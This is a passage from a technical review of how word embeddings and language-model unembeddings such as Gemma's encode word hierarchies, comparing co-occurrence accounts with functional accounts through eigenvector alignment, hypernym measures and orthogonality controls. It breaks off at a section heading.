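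The likely reason is that predicting the next word requires knowing which words can replace one another, and words for the same kind of thing usually can. The difference is one of degree, though, since skip-gram and the better type of recurrent network did about equally well at judging whether two words belong to the same category (73.7 and 73.4 percent correct). Language models also predict the next word, so their vectors might follow the taxonomy more closely than M* does, for reasons that pair counts don't capture.

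### Which word is the general one

Because M* is symmetric, a single entry doesn't show which word is the hypernym. The counts behind it don't help much, because they only show which word is more common, and the more common word isn't always the more general one ("dog" is probably more common than "mammal"). In the invented corpus from the beginning, "bird" accounts for 4 percent of the neighbours of "owl" (40 of 1,000), and "owl" for 0.8 percent of the neighbours of "bird" (40 of 5,000), only because "bird" is five times as common.

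Whole rows of counts may contain more information. According to the distributional inclusion hypothesis, the contexts of a narrow term are a subset of the contexts of a broader one, since whoever writes "cat" could write "animal" and still have a valid sentence. Here are some invented weights for the contexts of two words:

| Word | night | nest | feather | song | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
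| owl | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| bird | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

A measure called WeedsPrec gives the share of one word's weight that falls on contexts the other word also has. It is 10/10 = 1 for owl in bird but 13/20 = 0.65 for bird in owl, which correctly makes bird the general term. Another measure, invCL, also rewards the broader term for having contexts that the narrower one lacks:

invCL(x,y) = √[ CL(x,y) (1 − CL(y,x)) ], with CL(x,y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

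In the example, invCL is 0.67 for owl in bird and 0.32 for bird in owl.

Real text follows the hypothesis only loosely. Hardly anybody writes "the mammal chewed its leash", so "leash" occurs with "dog" but may not occur with "mammal". A third measure, SLQS, therefore does not test for inclusion. It is based on the assumption that general words occur in less informative contexts. It calculates how evenly each context word is spread over the vocabulary (its entropy) and compares the median entropy of the two words' contexts.

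Hearst patterns ("animals such as cats"), which Le and colleagues used for their hyperbolic embeddings, give the direction outright. Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, compared them with the measures above. They collected 431,000 distinct pairs from Wikipedia and news text, and arranged the counts in a table with specific terms as rows and general terms as columns. They then converted the counts to positive PMI and kept the r largest components of the singular value decomposition, which does for such a table roughly what eigenvectors do for a symmetric matrix. The score for "x is a y" is

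score(x,y) = uₓᵀ Σᵣ v_y

where Σᵣ is the diagonal matrix of the r largest singular values. Every word has one vector u as the specific term and another vector v as the general term, so the score can change when x and y are swapped. In the symmetric factorization of M*, each word has only one vector and the score can't change. The smaller number of components also fills gaps in the counts, since a word that never appeared with "animal" can get a high score if it resembles words that did.

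The table gives direction accuracy on BLESS, a set of pairs built around 200 concrete nouns. It also gives average precision for detecting hypernym pairs on BLESS and on another set, LEDS. Average precision is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. A random ranking would score about 0.09 on BLESS and 0.5 on LEDS.

| Method | Direction, BLESS | Detection, BLESS | Detection, LEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
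| Cosine | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| WeedsPrec | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| invCL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| SLQS, times cosine for detection | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Raw pattern counts | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Factorized patterns | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The cosine scores 0 on direction because it is symmetric, so it gives both directions the same score, and the test counts ties as errors. Raw pattern counts also do badly because pairs that never appear in a pattern tie at zero.

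The contrast between the two detection tests is more revealing. The false pairs in LEDS are random combinations, and invCL separates them from the true ones better than the patterns do. The false pairs in BLESS include siblings and parts of things, and there the cosine is hardly better than chance. Ordinary co-occurrence can thus identify related words but gives little help in picking out "is a" from other relations. (The distributional measures used a different corpus, although Roller and colleagues tried them on the pattern corpus too and found that this generally did no better.)

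### Classifiers that learn typical hypernyms

Another approach is to train a classifier on the vectors of known hypernym pairs. Omer Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that such classifiers had mostly learned which words are typical hypernyms. For a linear classifier, the reason is that the score has a separate term for each word. If the classifier receives a word's vector x and a candidate hypernym's vector y side by side, its score is a·x + b·y for some learned a and b. Its preference for "animal" over "tool" as the hypernym is then b·(animal − tool), whatever x is. Giving it the difference y − x doesn't help, because that score also has a separate term for each word.

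*Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that such a model could accept screen–animal as readily as dog–animal. *HyperLex* (2016), a collection of human ratings of the degree to which one thing is a kind of another, reports that trained models gave high scores even to plant–animal. Researchers now often test on words that don't appear in the training set. The BERT probe's accuracy fell to near chance under this kind of test.

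Later work found that the classifiers learn something more useful than a list of words. Stephen Roller and Katrin Erk, in *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016), replied that the classifiers can pick up traces of the patterns themselves. If the vectors record grammatical contexts, a classifier can detect that "animals" often comes before "such as" and "cats" often comes after it, even if the two words never appear in the same phrase. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers learn regions of the vector space where typical hypernyms lie, so training on "device" helps with the new word "appliance". *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) argues that knowing how often a word is a hypernym is useful in practice, because the system has usually already seen both words of a new pair separately.

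All this information concerns how general a word is, which resembles the depth that scaling modes capture. A program could combine generality with closeness and guess that the more general of two related words is the hypernym. Multiplying SLQS by the cosine does roughly this. It scores 0.15 on BLESS, which suggests that the combination is still too crude to separate hypernyms from other related words.

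### How much of the premise the theory needs

Nava and Wyart's premise concerns only undirected distance, so the direction problem limits what their theory can explain but doesn't contradict it. The evidence supports an average decline in M* with distance, but it doesn't show that M* depends on distance alone or is positive throughout. The main prediction can still hold under weaker assumptions.

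In the seven-word tree, let a be the value of M* for a word with itself, s the value for bottom-level siblings such as flower and tree, and c the value for bottom-level words from opposite sides, such as flower and bird. The split between flower and tree has eigenvalue a − s. In the split block for organism, the bottom-level entry is a + s − 2c, and the block's largest eigenvalue is at least this large. The broad split therefore comes first whenever s is greater than c.

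This requires M* to treat matching branches alike, but it doesn't require an exponential decline, positive values or the same value for every pair at a given distance. For instance, the phrase "plants and animals" might make those two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, instead of 1.18 times. With the other fitted values unchanged, the eigenvalue of the root split would fall from 2.71 to 2.47, still well above the 1.80 of the finer splits.

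The fitted averages satisfy the condition, with s = 0.166 and c = 0.014. But the difference is small compared with the possible range of M*, and themes could reverse it in an individual tree. For example, in a tree with birds on one side and mammals on the other, "hen" might occur more often with "cow" than with "owl".

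## Whether trained embeddings show the predicted eigenvectors

The seven-word tree of organisms shows the predicted pattern in both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's, but Nava and Wyart chose that tree as an illustration. They fixed its top levels to match an example from Park and colleagues, then filled in the rest with a rule that avoids rare words. Their quantitative evidence comes from larger trees drawn at random.

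### Trees of fifteen words

Each of these is a perfect binary tree with three levels below the root, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 words. To build one, Nava and Wyart start with a concept in the pruned WordNet tree and pick two of its children, then two children of each of those, then two children of each of the resulting four. They choose the pairs so that every possible tree under a root is equally likely.

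This favours branches with many words. Suppose a root has three children, A, B and C, which have 10, 3 and 2 children of their own. A two-level tree uses two of the root's children and a pair of children from each. There are 45 possible pairs under A, 3 under B and 1 under C, so the root has 45 × 3 + 45 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 183 such trees, and A appears in 180 of them. The sampled trees also share many words, so 5,000 trees, the most that Nava and Wyart drew for any root, provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

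All trees of this shape have the same table of distances, so the theory makes one prediction for all of them. Nava and Wyart evaluate the fitted exponential kernel at those distances and take the eigenvectors of the resulting 15-by-15 matrix. Of the kernel's two constants, only the decay rate affects the eigenvectors, because the other multiplies the whole matrix.

They compare this prediction with two measured Gram matrices for the same fifteen words. The first uses word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions, which they computed by diagonalizing M* for all 11,735 words instead of training a network. The kernel also comes from averages of M*, so this comparison tests whether an average over all of WordNet describes individual trees.

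The second matrix uses Gemma 2B's whitened unembeddings. This is a more independent test because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting the next token in 3 trillion tokens of text, and none of them were used to calculate the predicted eigenvectors.

### Scoring the match

The score is the eigenspace alignment

g(k) = ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖² / k

where the columns of Uₖ are the top k measured eigenvectors and those of Vₖ the top k predicted ones. In other words, it adds up the squared inner products between every measured and every predicted eigenvector, then divides by k. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular.

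Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be misleading because noise can mix splits with equal eigenvalues, such as the plant and animal splits in the seven-word tree. If noise mixes these two equally, each measured eigenvector has a squared inner product of 0.5 with each clean split, so a one-to-one comparison would give half the perfect score. But the four squared inner products add up to 2, the maximum for a two-dimensional space.

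For fifteen words, the fitted kernel gives these modes:

| k | Modes added since the row above | Eigenvalue | Chance level k/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top scaling mode | 3.89 | 0.07 |
| 2 | split at the root | 3.36 | 0.13 |
| 4 | splits at the root's two children | 2.71 | 0.27 |
| 5 | second scaling mode | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 9 | splits at the four grandchildren | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 15 | six remaining modes | 1.66 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

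The chance level is k/15, because a predicted eigenvector has a squared length of 1 and a random k-dimensional space inside 15 dimensions contains, on average, k/15 of it. At k = 15 both sets span the entire space, so g(15) is 1 for any two matrices, even if one of them is pure noise. Scores for k just below 15 also mean little. Two 14-dimensional spaces inside 15 dimensions must share at least 13 dimensions, so g(14) is always at least 13/14, or about 0.93.

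Ties can still lower the score at the values of k missing from the table. At k = 3, the predicted space includes only one direction from the two-dimensional space of the tied splits, and the computer returns an arbitrary one. Even a measured matrix with exactly the right structure and a trace of random noise would then score about 0.83 on average, so dips in g(k) at these values don't count against the theory.

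To summarize a curve, Nava and Wyart sum g(k) − k/15 over all fifteen values of k and call the result the alignment area. The area is 0 at chance and 7 for a perfect match, or about 6.4 if noise breaks the ties at random.

### Results and controls

For trees under organism and trees under cognition, both kinds of vectors align with the prediction better than shuffled vectors do. The same holds for the alignment areas across all 21 roots that have trees of this size. Nava and Wyart show these results only in charts, without numerical alignment values.

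The chance level k/15 is too easy to beat. If fifteen vectors share a large common component, the top eigenvector of their Gram matrix has nearly the same value for every word. The predicted top eigenvector is also positive for every word, and its squared inner product with a constant unit vector is 0.87. Vectors without any taxonomy could therefore score 0.87 at k = 1, where the chance level is 0.07.

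This is why the shuffled baselines matter, especially the within-tree shuffle, which preserves any component that a tree's fifteen vectors share. The correctly placed vectors outperform both this baseline and the shuffle across the whole vocabulary, so the result depends on the words' positions in the tree as well as on which words were chosen.

But the within-tree shuffle also moves words between levels. If general words tended to have longer vectors than specific ones, for example, the correct arrangement could beat the shuffle at k = 1 without separating any branches. Permuting words only within their own level would rule out this explanation, but Nava and Wyart don't report that control. Still, depth alone can't produce a high score at every k, because seven of the first nine predicted modes are splits between branches.

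They also replaced the exponential kernel with the power law fitted to the same averages, and the alignment stayed above both baselines. This was to be expected, because diagonalizing the two predicted matrices gives the same types of modes in the same order for the first nine modes. The control confirms that the exact curve is unimportant, but we can't use it to determine which curve is right.

Skipping the whitening step is a more informative check, since whitening can change angles drastically. With Gemma's unembeddings only centred, the alignment remained well above both baselines. (It was much weaker for vectors from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.)

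Smaller trees allow a broader test, because a tree with two levels below the root needs only seven words, and 144 roots have at least one such tree. The alignment area exceeded the within-tree baseline for most of these roots. The result is therefore fairly general across WordNet's nouns, but it covers at most three rounds of splitting.

### The whole vocabulary

In all these tests, Nava and Wyart compute eigenvectors only for words they have already selected with WordNet. The eigenvectors of a small block of a matrix need not resemble any leading eigenvector of the full matrix. The root split in the table has an eigenvalue of 3.36, whereas a theme shared by 100 words can contribute an eigenvalue of about 50. The directions that separate plants from animals within a tree could therefore rank far below the leading eigenvectors for the full vocabulary.

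Whitening Gemma's vectors gives every direction the same variance across the full vocabulary, so all the eigenvalues are equal and don't rank the directions. An order from broad to fine can appear only within a selected subset of the words.

Other embeddings do have leading directions for the whole vocabulary, and what these represent depends on the method. Karkada and colleagues found that they represent topics for M* on Wikipedia. In several standard embeddings, they mostly reflect word frequency. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined vectors from word2vec, GloVe (another method based on co-occurrence counts) and several other methods, and found that all the words in a set shared a large common vector. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, this common vector had a length of 1.25, while the word vectors had an average length of 2.32. After they subtracted it, about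 ten of the 300 dimensions still had much more variance than the others, and a word's position along the first two was visibly related to its frequency. *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders* (2021) reports a similar result for the 500,000 most frequent words in GloVe, where common words lie closer to the top singular vector.

M* divides out the frequency of each word, which probably explains why Karkada and colleagues found topics instead.

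Mu and Viswanath then removed the common vector and the top three directions from word2vec, and used a clustering program to sort words into categories such as animals and places. The share of correctly sorted words rose from 72.0 to 81.7 percent on one set of words and from 75.0 to 84.1 percent on another. When they removed two directions from GloVe, the scores on these two sets didn't change. If those directions had separated the broadest categories, removing them should have lowered the scores. But *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) cites work by Raunak and colleagues in which removing the top directions did not always help.

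The first principal component can also reflect grammar. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) analyzes word vectors from a network that translates Czech into English. The vectors' first principal component separated verbs from nouns, and it did so again when the network was retrained from different random starting points. Nava and Wyart could hardly have found this split, because they kept only words that WordNet lists as nouns.

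Topic, frequency and part of speech all help predict a word's neighbours, so it is not surprising that they take up the leading directions. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns words inside one regular tree, but it does rule out the stronger claim that the top eigenvectors of a language's vocabulary follow a taxonomy from its root downwards.

### Clusters from next-word statistics

Word2vec-style counts ignore order, whereas a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, therefore start from a different table. It has a row for each word and a column for each context, and the entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. They call this the support matrix. Here is an invented example with contexts of the form "The organism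 that … is":

| Next word | moves | grows roots | has feathers | has gills | has petals | has a trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to centre the table by subtracting each column's mean, so that the column for "moves" becomes 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5. This removes what all words have in common, which can't affect a prediction because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each dimension, a singular value decomposition of the centred table gives a list of values for the words and a matching list for the contexts. In the example, the first dimension separates the animals from the plants, with a singular value of 1.73. Two others separate bird from fish and flower from tree, each with a singular value of 1.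 The broad split again comes first, although the table contains no counts of how often two words occur together.

Only the zeros and ones matter, not the frequencies, because training keeps lowering the relative scores of words that never follow a context. Suppose "bird" follows some context 90 percent of the time, "fish" 10 percent of the time, and "tree" never. A score difference of log 9, about 2.2, gives the correct ratio of "bird" to "fish". But no finite difference can give "tree" a probability of zero, so its score keeps falling relative to the others. After long enough training, these growing differences dominate the vectors, and they depend only on which words can follow which contexts.

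The argument relies on several idealizations. Zhao and Thrampoulidis let every context have its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a real model computes that vector from the words. They also assume that the model has at least as many dimensions as its vocabulary has words, which isn't true of models like Gemma. Finally, the centred table stands in for the exact solution. The match between the two has been proved for symmetric cases and otherwise rests on experiments.

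To see what the dimensions represent in real text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and did the same with a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Individual dimensions were hard to interpret, but combinations of them were easier, so they grouped words into clusters by the signs of their values. With two dimensions, each word has one of four sign patterns (++, +−, −+ or −−), and with p dimensions it has one of 2^p. Each pattern corresponds to an orthant, the p-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The larger a word's absolute values, the more typical it is of its cluster.

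In TinyStories, the words with positive values in the first two dimensions were verbs. The third dimension divided them into past tense (positive) and present tense (negative), and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from the other present-tense verbs. Other patterns corresponded to prepositions and to proper names. The Wikipedia text had clusters of months, numbers and units.

These clusters are mostly grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and simple contexts. When they applied the same method to the output vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they found further clusters with recognizable meanings. Unlike the test on fifteen-word trees, this analysis covered a full vocabulary and used no predefined taxonomy. However, they judged the clusters by looking at the 40 most typical words in each, and they report no score or comparison with shuffled data.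 They also say that only some of the sign patterns give coherent groups.

### Two meanings of hierarchy

In Nava and Wyart's trees, the hierarchy consists of "is-a" relations between words. Each general concept is a word with its own vector, and its place in the hierarchy comes from WordNet. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's hierarchy consists of nested clusters. "Walked" belongs to the cluster of past-tense verbs, which lies inside the cluster of verbs, but no vector has to represent "verb" as a more general word. These clusters also classify the word "walked" rather than the act of walking, which isn't a kind of verb.

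The clusters would be nested even if the vectors were random, because the method cuts existing clusters in two with each added dimension. Evidence is needed to show that the clusters are meaningful and that the broad ones need fewer dimensions. By contrast, random vectors would fail Nava and Wyart's test, because the predicted tree is fixed before the comparison.

The two approaches also treat irrelevant words differently. The split between bird and fish is zero for flower and tree, so it leaves plants out, whereas a sign pattern has no neutral value in practice. The dimension that separates past from present verbs also gives every noun a plus or a minus, which may have nothing to do with tense. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a small artificial dataset of plants and animals in which this happens. Its second dimension separates mammals from other animals, but among the contexts for plants it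 also separates growing roots from reproducing by pollen. One dimension makes finer distinctions in both branches, much like the mixtures that tied splits produce. Interpreted on its own, it would put mammals and roots in the same category, so it has to be interpreted after the first dimension has separated animals from plants.

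## Whether near-orthogonality is evidence of hierarchy

Nava and Wyart's alignment scores concern the vectors of single words. The main evidence for the functional account uses one vector per concept instead. Park and colleagues predicted that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the parent's and child's vectors, and the cosines they measured in Gemma were close to 0. These cosines support the theory only if vectors without a hierarchy would give a different result.

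### Right angles without a taxonomy

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Nandi Schoots and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code with the same settings on material where they did not expect the predicted geometry.

They began with a list of emotions from ChatGPT, divided into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected words like "bliss" to have negative values along the sadness direction. The joy words scattered around zero instead, much as in the plots for animals. They then made up five nonsense categories of roughly 100 objects each, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories also produced right angles and polytopes. So did the real animal categories when a random, untrained matrix replaced Gemma's unembeddings.

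The emotions are the weakest of these controls because joy is a kind of emotion, so the list is itself a small taxonomy. Park and colleagues' theory also predicts a value of zero for every word that lacks an attribute, whether the word is an opposite or unrelated. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are stronger evidence against treating near-orthogonality as a sign of hierarchy, although Golechha and colleagues plot selected categories rather than reporting cosines over all of WordNet.

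The polytopes are easy to explain, because three points form a triangle unless they happen to lie on one line, and five points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex unless a similar coincidence occurs. Park and colleagues also make the stronger prediction that a category's words cluster at its corner of the simplex, but they computed the corners in their plots from the same words they displayed.

A reader commenting on the online version of *Intricacies* raised a similar problem with the plot of animal against mammal. The animal direction already includes the mammal words, so those words score high on both axes almost automatically. The reader added that the code seems to get the vertical axis by removing the animal component from the mammal vector, which would make the axes perpendicular by construction.

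### Random directions in many dimensions

Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles to high dimension. The inner product of two random vectors is a sum of many positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel. In n dimensions, their cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.022 in Gemma's 2,048, where about 95 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044.

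This assumes that the vectors spread equally over all dimensions. If nearly all their variation lay in 100 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.1. Whitening removes such inequalities. For k whitened vectors of equal length, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is about

1/n − 1/k

regardless of how they were arranged before. With Gemma's 256,128 tokens, the typical cosine is again 0.022, the same as for random vectors. Related words can still be similar, because the pairs within one category are a tiny fraction of the 33 billion pairs in the vocabulary.

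Golechha and colleagues argue that when a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes all token vectors perpendicular, so the predicted right angles hold for any categories, even invented ones. Their example has six tokens, a to f. The first three are "bleggs", and a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The main prediction is that the blegg vector is perpendicular to the lant vector minus the blegg vector. They write the blegg vector as a + b + c, which doesn't satisfy this. If the tokens have length 1, the inner product of a + b + c with a − (a + b + c) is 1 − 3 = −2. With the average (a + b + c)/3 as the blegg vector, the inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

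The correction shows that high dimension isn't a sufficient explanation. Suppose the parent's vector p and the child's vector c are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long. Then

cos(c − p, p) = (c·p − p·p) / (‖c − p‖ ‖p‖) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Unrelated concepts should therefore give −0.71, not 0. Random words give 0 only if the parent's vector is an average that includes the child's words.

### What averaging guarantees

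Suppose that each concept's vector is the plain average of its words and that the children divide the parent's words among themselves. If child i has a share wᵢ of the words and the average cᵢ, the parent's vector is p = Σ wᵢcᵢ. It follows that

Σ wᵢ (cᵢ − p)·p = (Σ wᵢcᵢ − p)·p = (p − p)·p = 0

This holds for any vectors at all. If one child's difference has a positive inner product with the parent, another child's must have a negative one. Here are two cases with two children of equal size in two dimensions:

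| Child 1 | Child 2 | Parent | Differences from parent | Cosines with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 and 0 |
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0.71 and −0.71 |

The cosines average zero in both rows, but only the first row has right angles. An average near zero over hundreds of WordNet concepts is therefore no evidence for the theory, and only the spread of the individual cosines is informative. In WordNet, the average is guaranteed to be only approximately zero, because some of a parent's words belong to no child on the list and others belong to several.

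In Gemma the individual cosines are also fairly small, which means that each child's average lies about equally far along the parent's direction. The average for mammals, for example, lies about as far along the animal direction as the average for birds. A false category can have much larger cosines. If a category consisted of the mammals and an equal number of random words, and the two groups' averages were perpendicular with the mammals' average twice as long, the cosine would be 0.6 for the mammals and −0.6 for the random words.

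But unrelated words can meet this condition too. In the next table, each concept in the seven-word organism tree is a plain average of word vectors, so animal is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and bird is just the vector for "bird". One column uses vectors whose inner products follow Nava and Wyart's fitted kernel. The other uses seven perpendicular vectors of equal length, which contain no taxonomy.

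| Child | Parent in the test | Cosine, fitted kernel | Cosine, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | animal | −0.04 | 0 |
| animal | organism | −0.02 | 0 |
| bird | plant (wrong) | −0.56 | −0.50 |
| animal | plant (wrong) | −0.69 | −0.71 |

The angles for the unrelated words are closer to 90 degrees. In both columns, a wrong parent gives a strongly negative cosine. Park and colleagues compare true parents with random ones, as do Nava and Wyart. The difference they find would appear even if the words had no meaning.

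### The discriminant estimator

Park and colleagues' discriminant estimator reduces to the plain average only if a concept's words vary equally in all directions. The Ledoit-Wolf correction moves the estimator towards that case, and Park and colleagues describe the two vectors as similar.

The identity still holds exactly if we use the discriminant vector for the parent and plain averages for the children, because the discriminant vector ℓ is the projection of the parent's average m onto a line, so ℓ·m = ‖ℓ‖². If we use discriminant vectors for the children too, the identity need not hold. In the first row of the two-dimensional example, if each child's words scatter twice as widely along the second axis as along the first, the children's vectors become (2.09, 0.26) and (2.09, −0.26), the parent's vector remains (2, 0), and both cosines are 0.33.

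A mean near zero is therefore slightly more informative with this estimator than with plain averages, but the difference seems small in practice. When Park and colleagues shuffled Gemma's unembeddings and used complete word lists, their estimator still gave cosines close to 0.

### The 70 percent samples

Park and colleagues' better control, which used a separate 70 percent sample of words for each concept, gave cosines of around −0.2 for shuffled vectors and near 0 for real ones. They point out that −0.2 is far from zero for a space with so many dimensions.

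Plain averages of perpendicular words lead to almost the same figure. Let the parent have r times as many words as the child. Each word in the child's sample has a 70 percent chance of also being in the parent's sample, and the expected inner products give

cos ≈ −0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 for r = 2, −0.19 for r = 3 and −0.14 for r = 5. The value for shuffled vectors is what we would expect from the missing overlap, so the value for the real vectors needs explaining.

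The cosines could stay near 0 merely because animal words resemble one another. Suppose the parent has 100 words whose vectors share a common component, and the squared length of that component is a tenth that of the rest of each vector. The averages then depend less on which words are in the sample, and for r = 2 the cosine shrinks from −0.24 to −0.08. With 500 words it shrinks to −0.04.

In this calculation, the child's words have nothing in common beyond what they share with all the parent's words. A random half of the animal words would pass the test as well as the mammals do. The 70 percent control is therefore good evidence that WordNet's categories correspond to real similarities in Gemma, but it doesn't show that the model arranges one level of a hierarchy at right angles to the next. A useful control would replace each child with a random subset of the same size from its parent's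 words.

### The same pattern from a kernel alone

Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors by evaluating the fitted kernel at the tree distances between concepts and keeping the top 2,048 eigenvectors. The only inputs were the WordNet tree and the kernel's two constants, so no language model was involved. They then applied Park and colleagues' estimator to these vectors, using independent 70 percent samples.

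The parent-child differences were again nearly perpendicular to the parents. They weren't exactly perpendicular, even though the artificial vectors contain no noise, and the individual results varied more than Gemma's. Nava and Wyart conclude that co-occurrence alone can produce the pattern, without a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

This is a sound objection to treating the cosines as proof of the functional account, but it gives little support to the statistical account. Many sets of vectors would pass the test if the words in each category had something in common. Nava and Wyart also built the taxonomy into their vectors. Their result shows that a decaying kernel is enough to produce the pattern, but leaves open whether it does so in Gemma.

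Under the fitted kernel, two words have a cosine of 0.29 at distance 1, 0.08 at distance 2 and 0.007 at distance 4. Most words in a large category are far apart in the tree, so their vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the estimated category vector varies greatly with the sample of words. Gemma's smaller variation may mean that its categories are more coherent than the kernel implies.

Defenders of the functional account could cite this extra coherence as evidence, but the kernel is only an average over WordNet, and real counts could make some categories more coherent than that average suggests. A fairer comparison would use the word2vec-style vectors that Nava and Wyart computed from Wikipedia, but they report this test only for Gemma and the artificial vectors.

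### Held-out words and interventions

The functional account has evidence besides the cosines. Held-out words scored close to 1 on their own concept's vector, but close to 0 after shuffling. The averaging identity can't produce this result, because the held-out words weren't used to estimate the vector. The result is the strongest answer to Golechha and colleagues, whose random matrix should fail the same test. It doesn't answer Nava and Wyart, because held-out words in their artificial vectors also projected further onto their own concept's vector than random words did.

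Interventions seem closer to measuring function, since they test how adding a concept's vector changes the output. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the intended changes were large and the average side effects were tiny. But the vectors were computed from complete word lists, so every test word had already contributed to them.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect using two lists of N unrelated words each, with independent random vectors whose squared length averages 2,048, as in whitened Gemma vectors. Adding the normalized difference between the lists' averages changes the log-odds between them by about √(4,096/N), which is 9.1 for 50 words and 2.9 for 500. Side effects within a list vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4, because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues report intended changes between 5.1 and 14.4, and side effects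 with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5. Lists of unrelated words could therefore produce much of the pattern, so the experiment should be repeated with held-out words.

Even a clean result wouldn't favour the functional account over the statistical one, because the artificial vectors also produce one. The effect of an intervention at the final layer is an inner product, so we can compute it for these vectors too. In the seven-word tree with the fitted kernel, adding the normalized vector animal − plant raises the log-odds of "bird" against "flower" by 1.31. The log-odds of "bird" against "fish" stay exactly the same, because the two words occupy equivalent places in the tree.

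### Origin and function

A defender of the functional account can also accept that the geometry comes from word statistics and still argue that the model uses it. Nava and Wyart allow that the organization may be useful for function but conclude that it "is not driven by" function.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which shows that co-occurrence can produce the pattern but doesn't rule out a contribution from the prediction task. The two causes are also hard to separate in a language model, because its task is to reproduce the statistics of text. If many contexts make all animals more likely by about the same factor, a vector with that effect reduces the training loss because it captures this regularity in the text.

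### A test that could separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions only where the counts and the functional requirement disagree. Existing models allow a partial test. For every parent and child in WordNet, a researcher could compute the cosine in both Gemma and vectors based on real word counts from Wikipedia, using the same samples of words. Some children will deviate from a right angle in the count-based vectors, perhaps because farm animals share so many contexts. If the statistical account is correct, the same children should deviate in the same direction in Gemma. If the functional requirement has a separate effect, their angles should be closer to a right angle in Gemma than in the count-based vectors. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because Gemma's training text differs from Wikipedia and contains more information than pair counts.

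A cleaner experiment would use two artificial corpora with identical pair counts that differ only in the effect of combinations of context words. In the first, contexts that make an animal word likely would leave the odds of mammals against birds unchanged. In the second, the same contexts would raise those odds for some combinations and lower them for others, so that the shifts cancel in the pair counts. If pair counts determine concept geometry, small language models trained on the two corpora should have the same geometry. If the model trained on the first corpus had clearer right angles, on held-out words and against the random-subset control, the functional requirement would have an effect that pair counts can't explain.

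## Whether hierarchy is represented and used in the intermediate layers

If a model uses a taxonomy to answer questions, its residual stream should contain signs of that taxonomy. Unlike the unembeddings, residual stream vectors depend on the context.

### The middle layers of Gemma and Llama

Nava and Wyart repeated their alignment test in layer 9 of Gemma 2B and layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, halfway through each model. The eigenvectors again matched the tree better than both shuffled baselines did, but much less closely than they had with Gemma's unembeddings.

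Testing only one layer per model probably isn't the main reason for the weak result. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognize relations such as hypernymy in every layer of three models, and the best layer was usually only a few points better than the average across layers. For hypernym pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 75 percent in the best layer and 66 percent on average.

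The prompt may matter more. Nothing in Nava and Wyart's one-word prompts calls for the word's category. When Diera and Scherp gave Llama two bare words instead of a sentence containing them, the average accuracy of their probes fell from 72 to 55 percent. (They had trained the probes on sentences, so part of the drop comes from the change of format.)

A third possibility is that the middle layers contain the taxonomy along with much other information. Suppose the vectors for bird, fish, flower and tree are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first entry separates animals from plants, and the second records something unrelated, such as which words are likely to come next. The Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 36 for the unrelated contrast and 4 for animals against plants. Nava and Wyart's test would rank the unrelated contrast first, although a probe that read only the first entry would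 correctly classify all four words as animals or plants.

Diera and Scherp's results fit this explanation. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarity was nearly the same for pairs of synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, yet probes could distinguish many of these pairs. Nava and Wyart's centring removes what all words share but not unrelated contrasts between words.

### A linear map from child to parent

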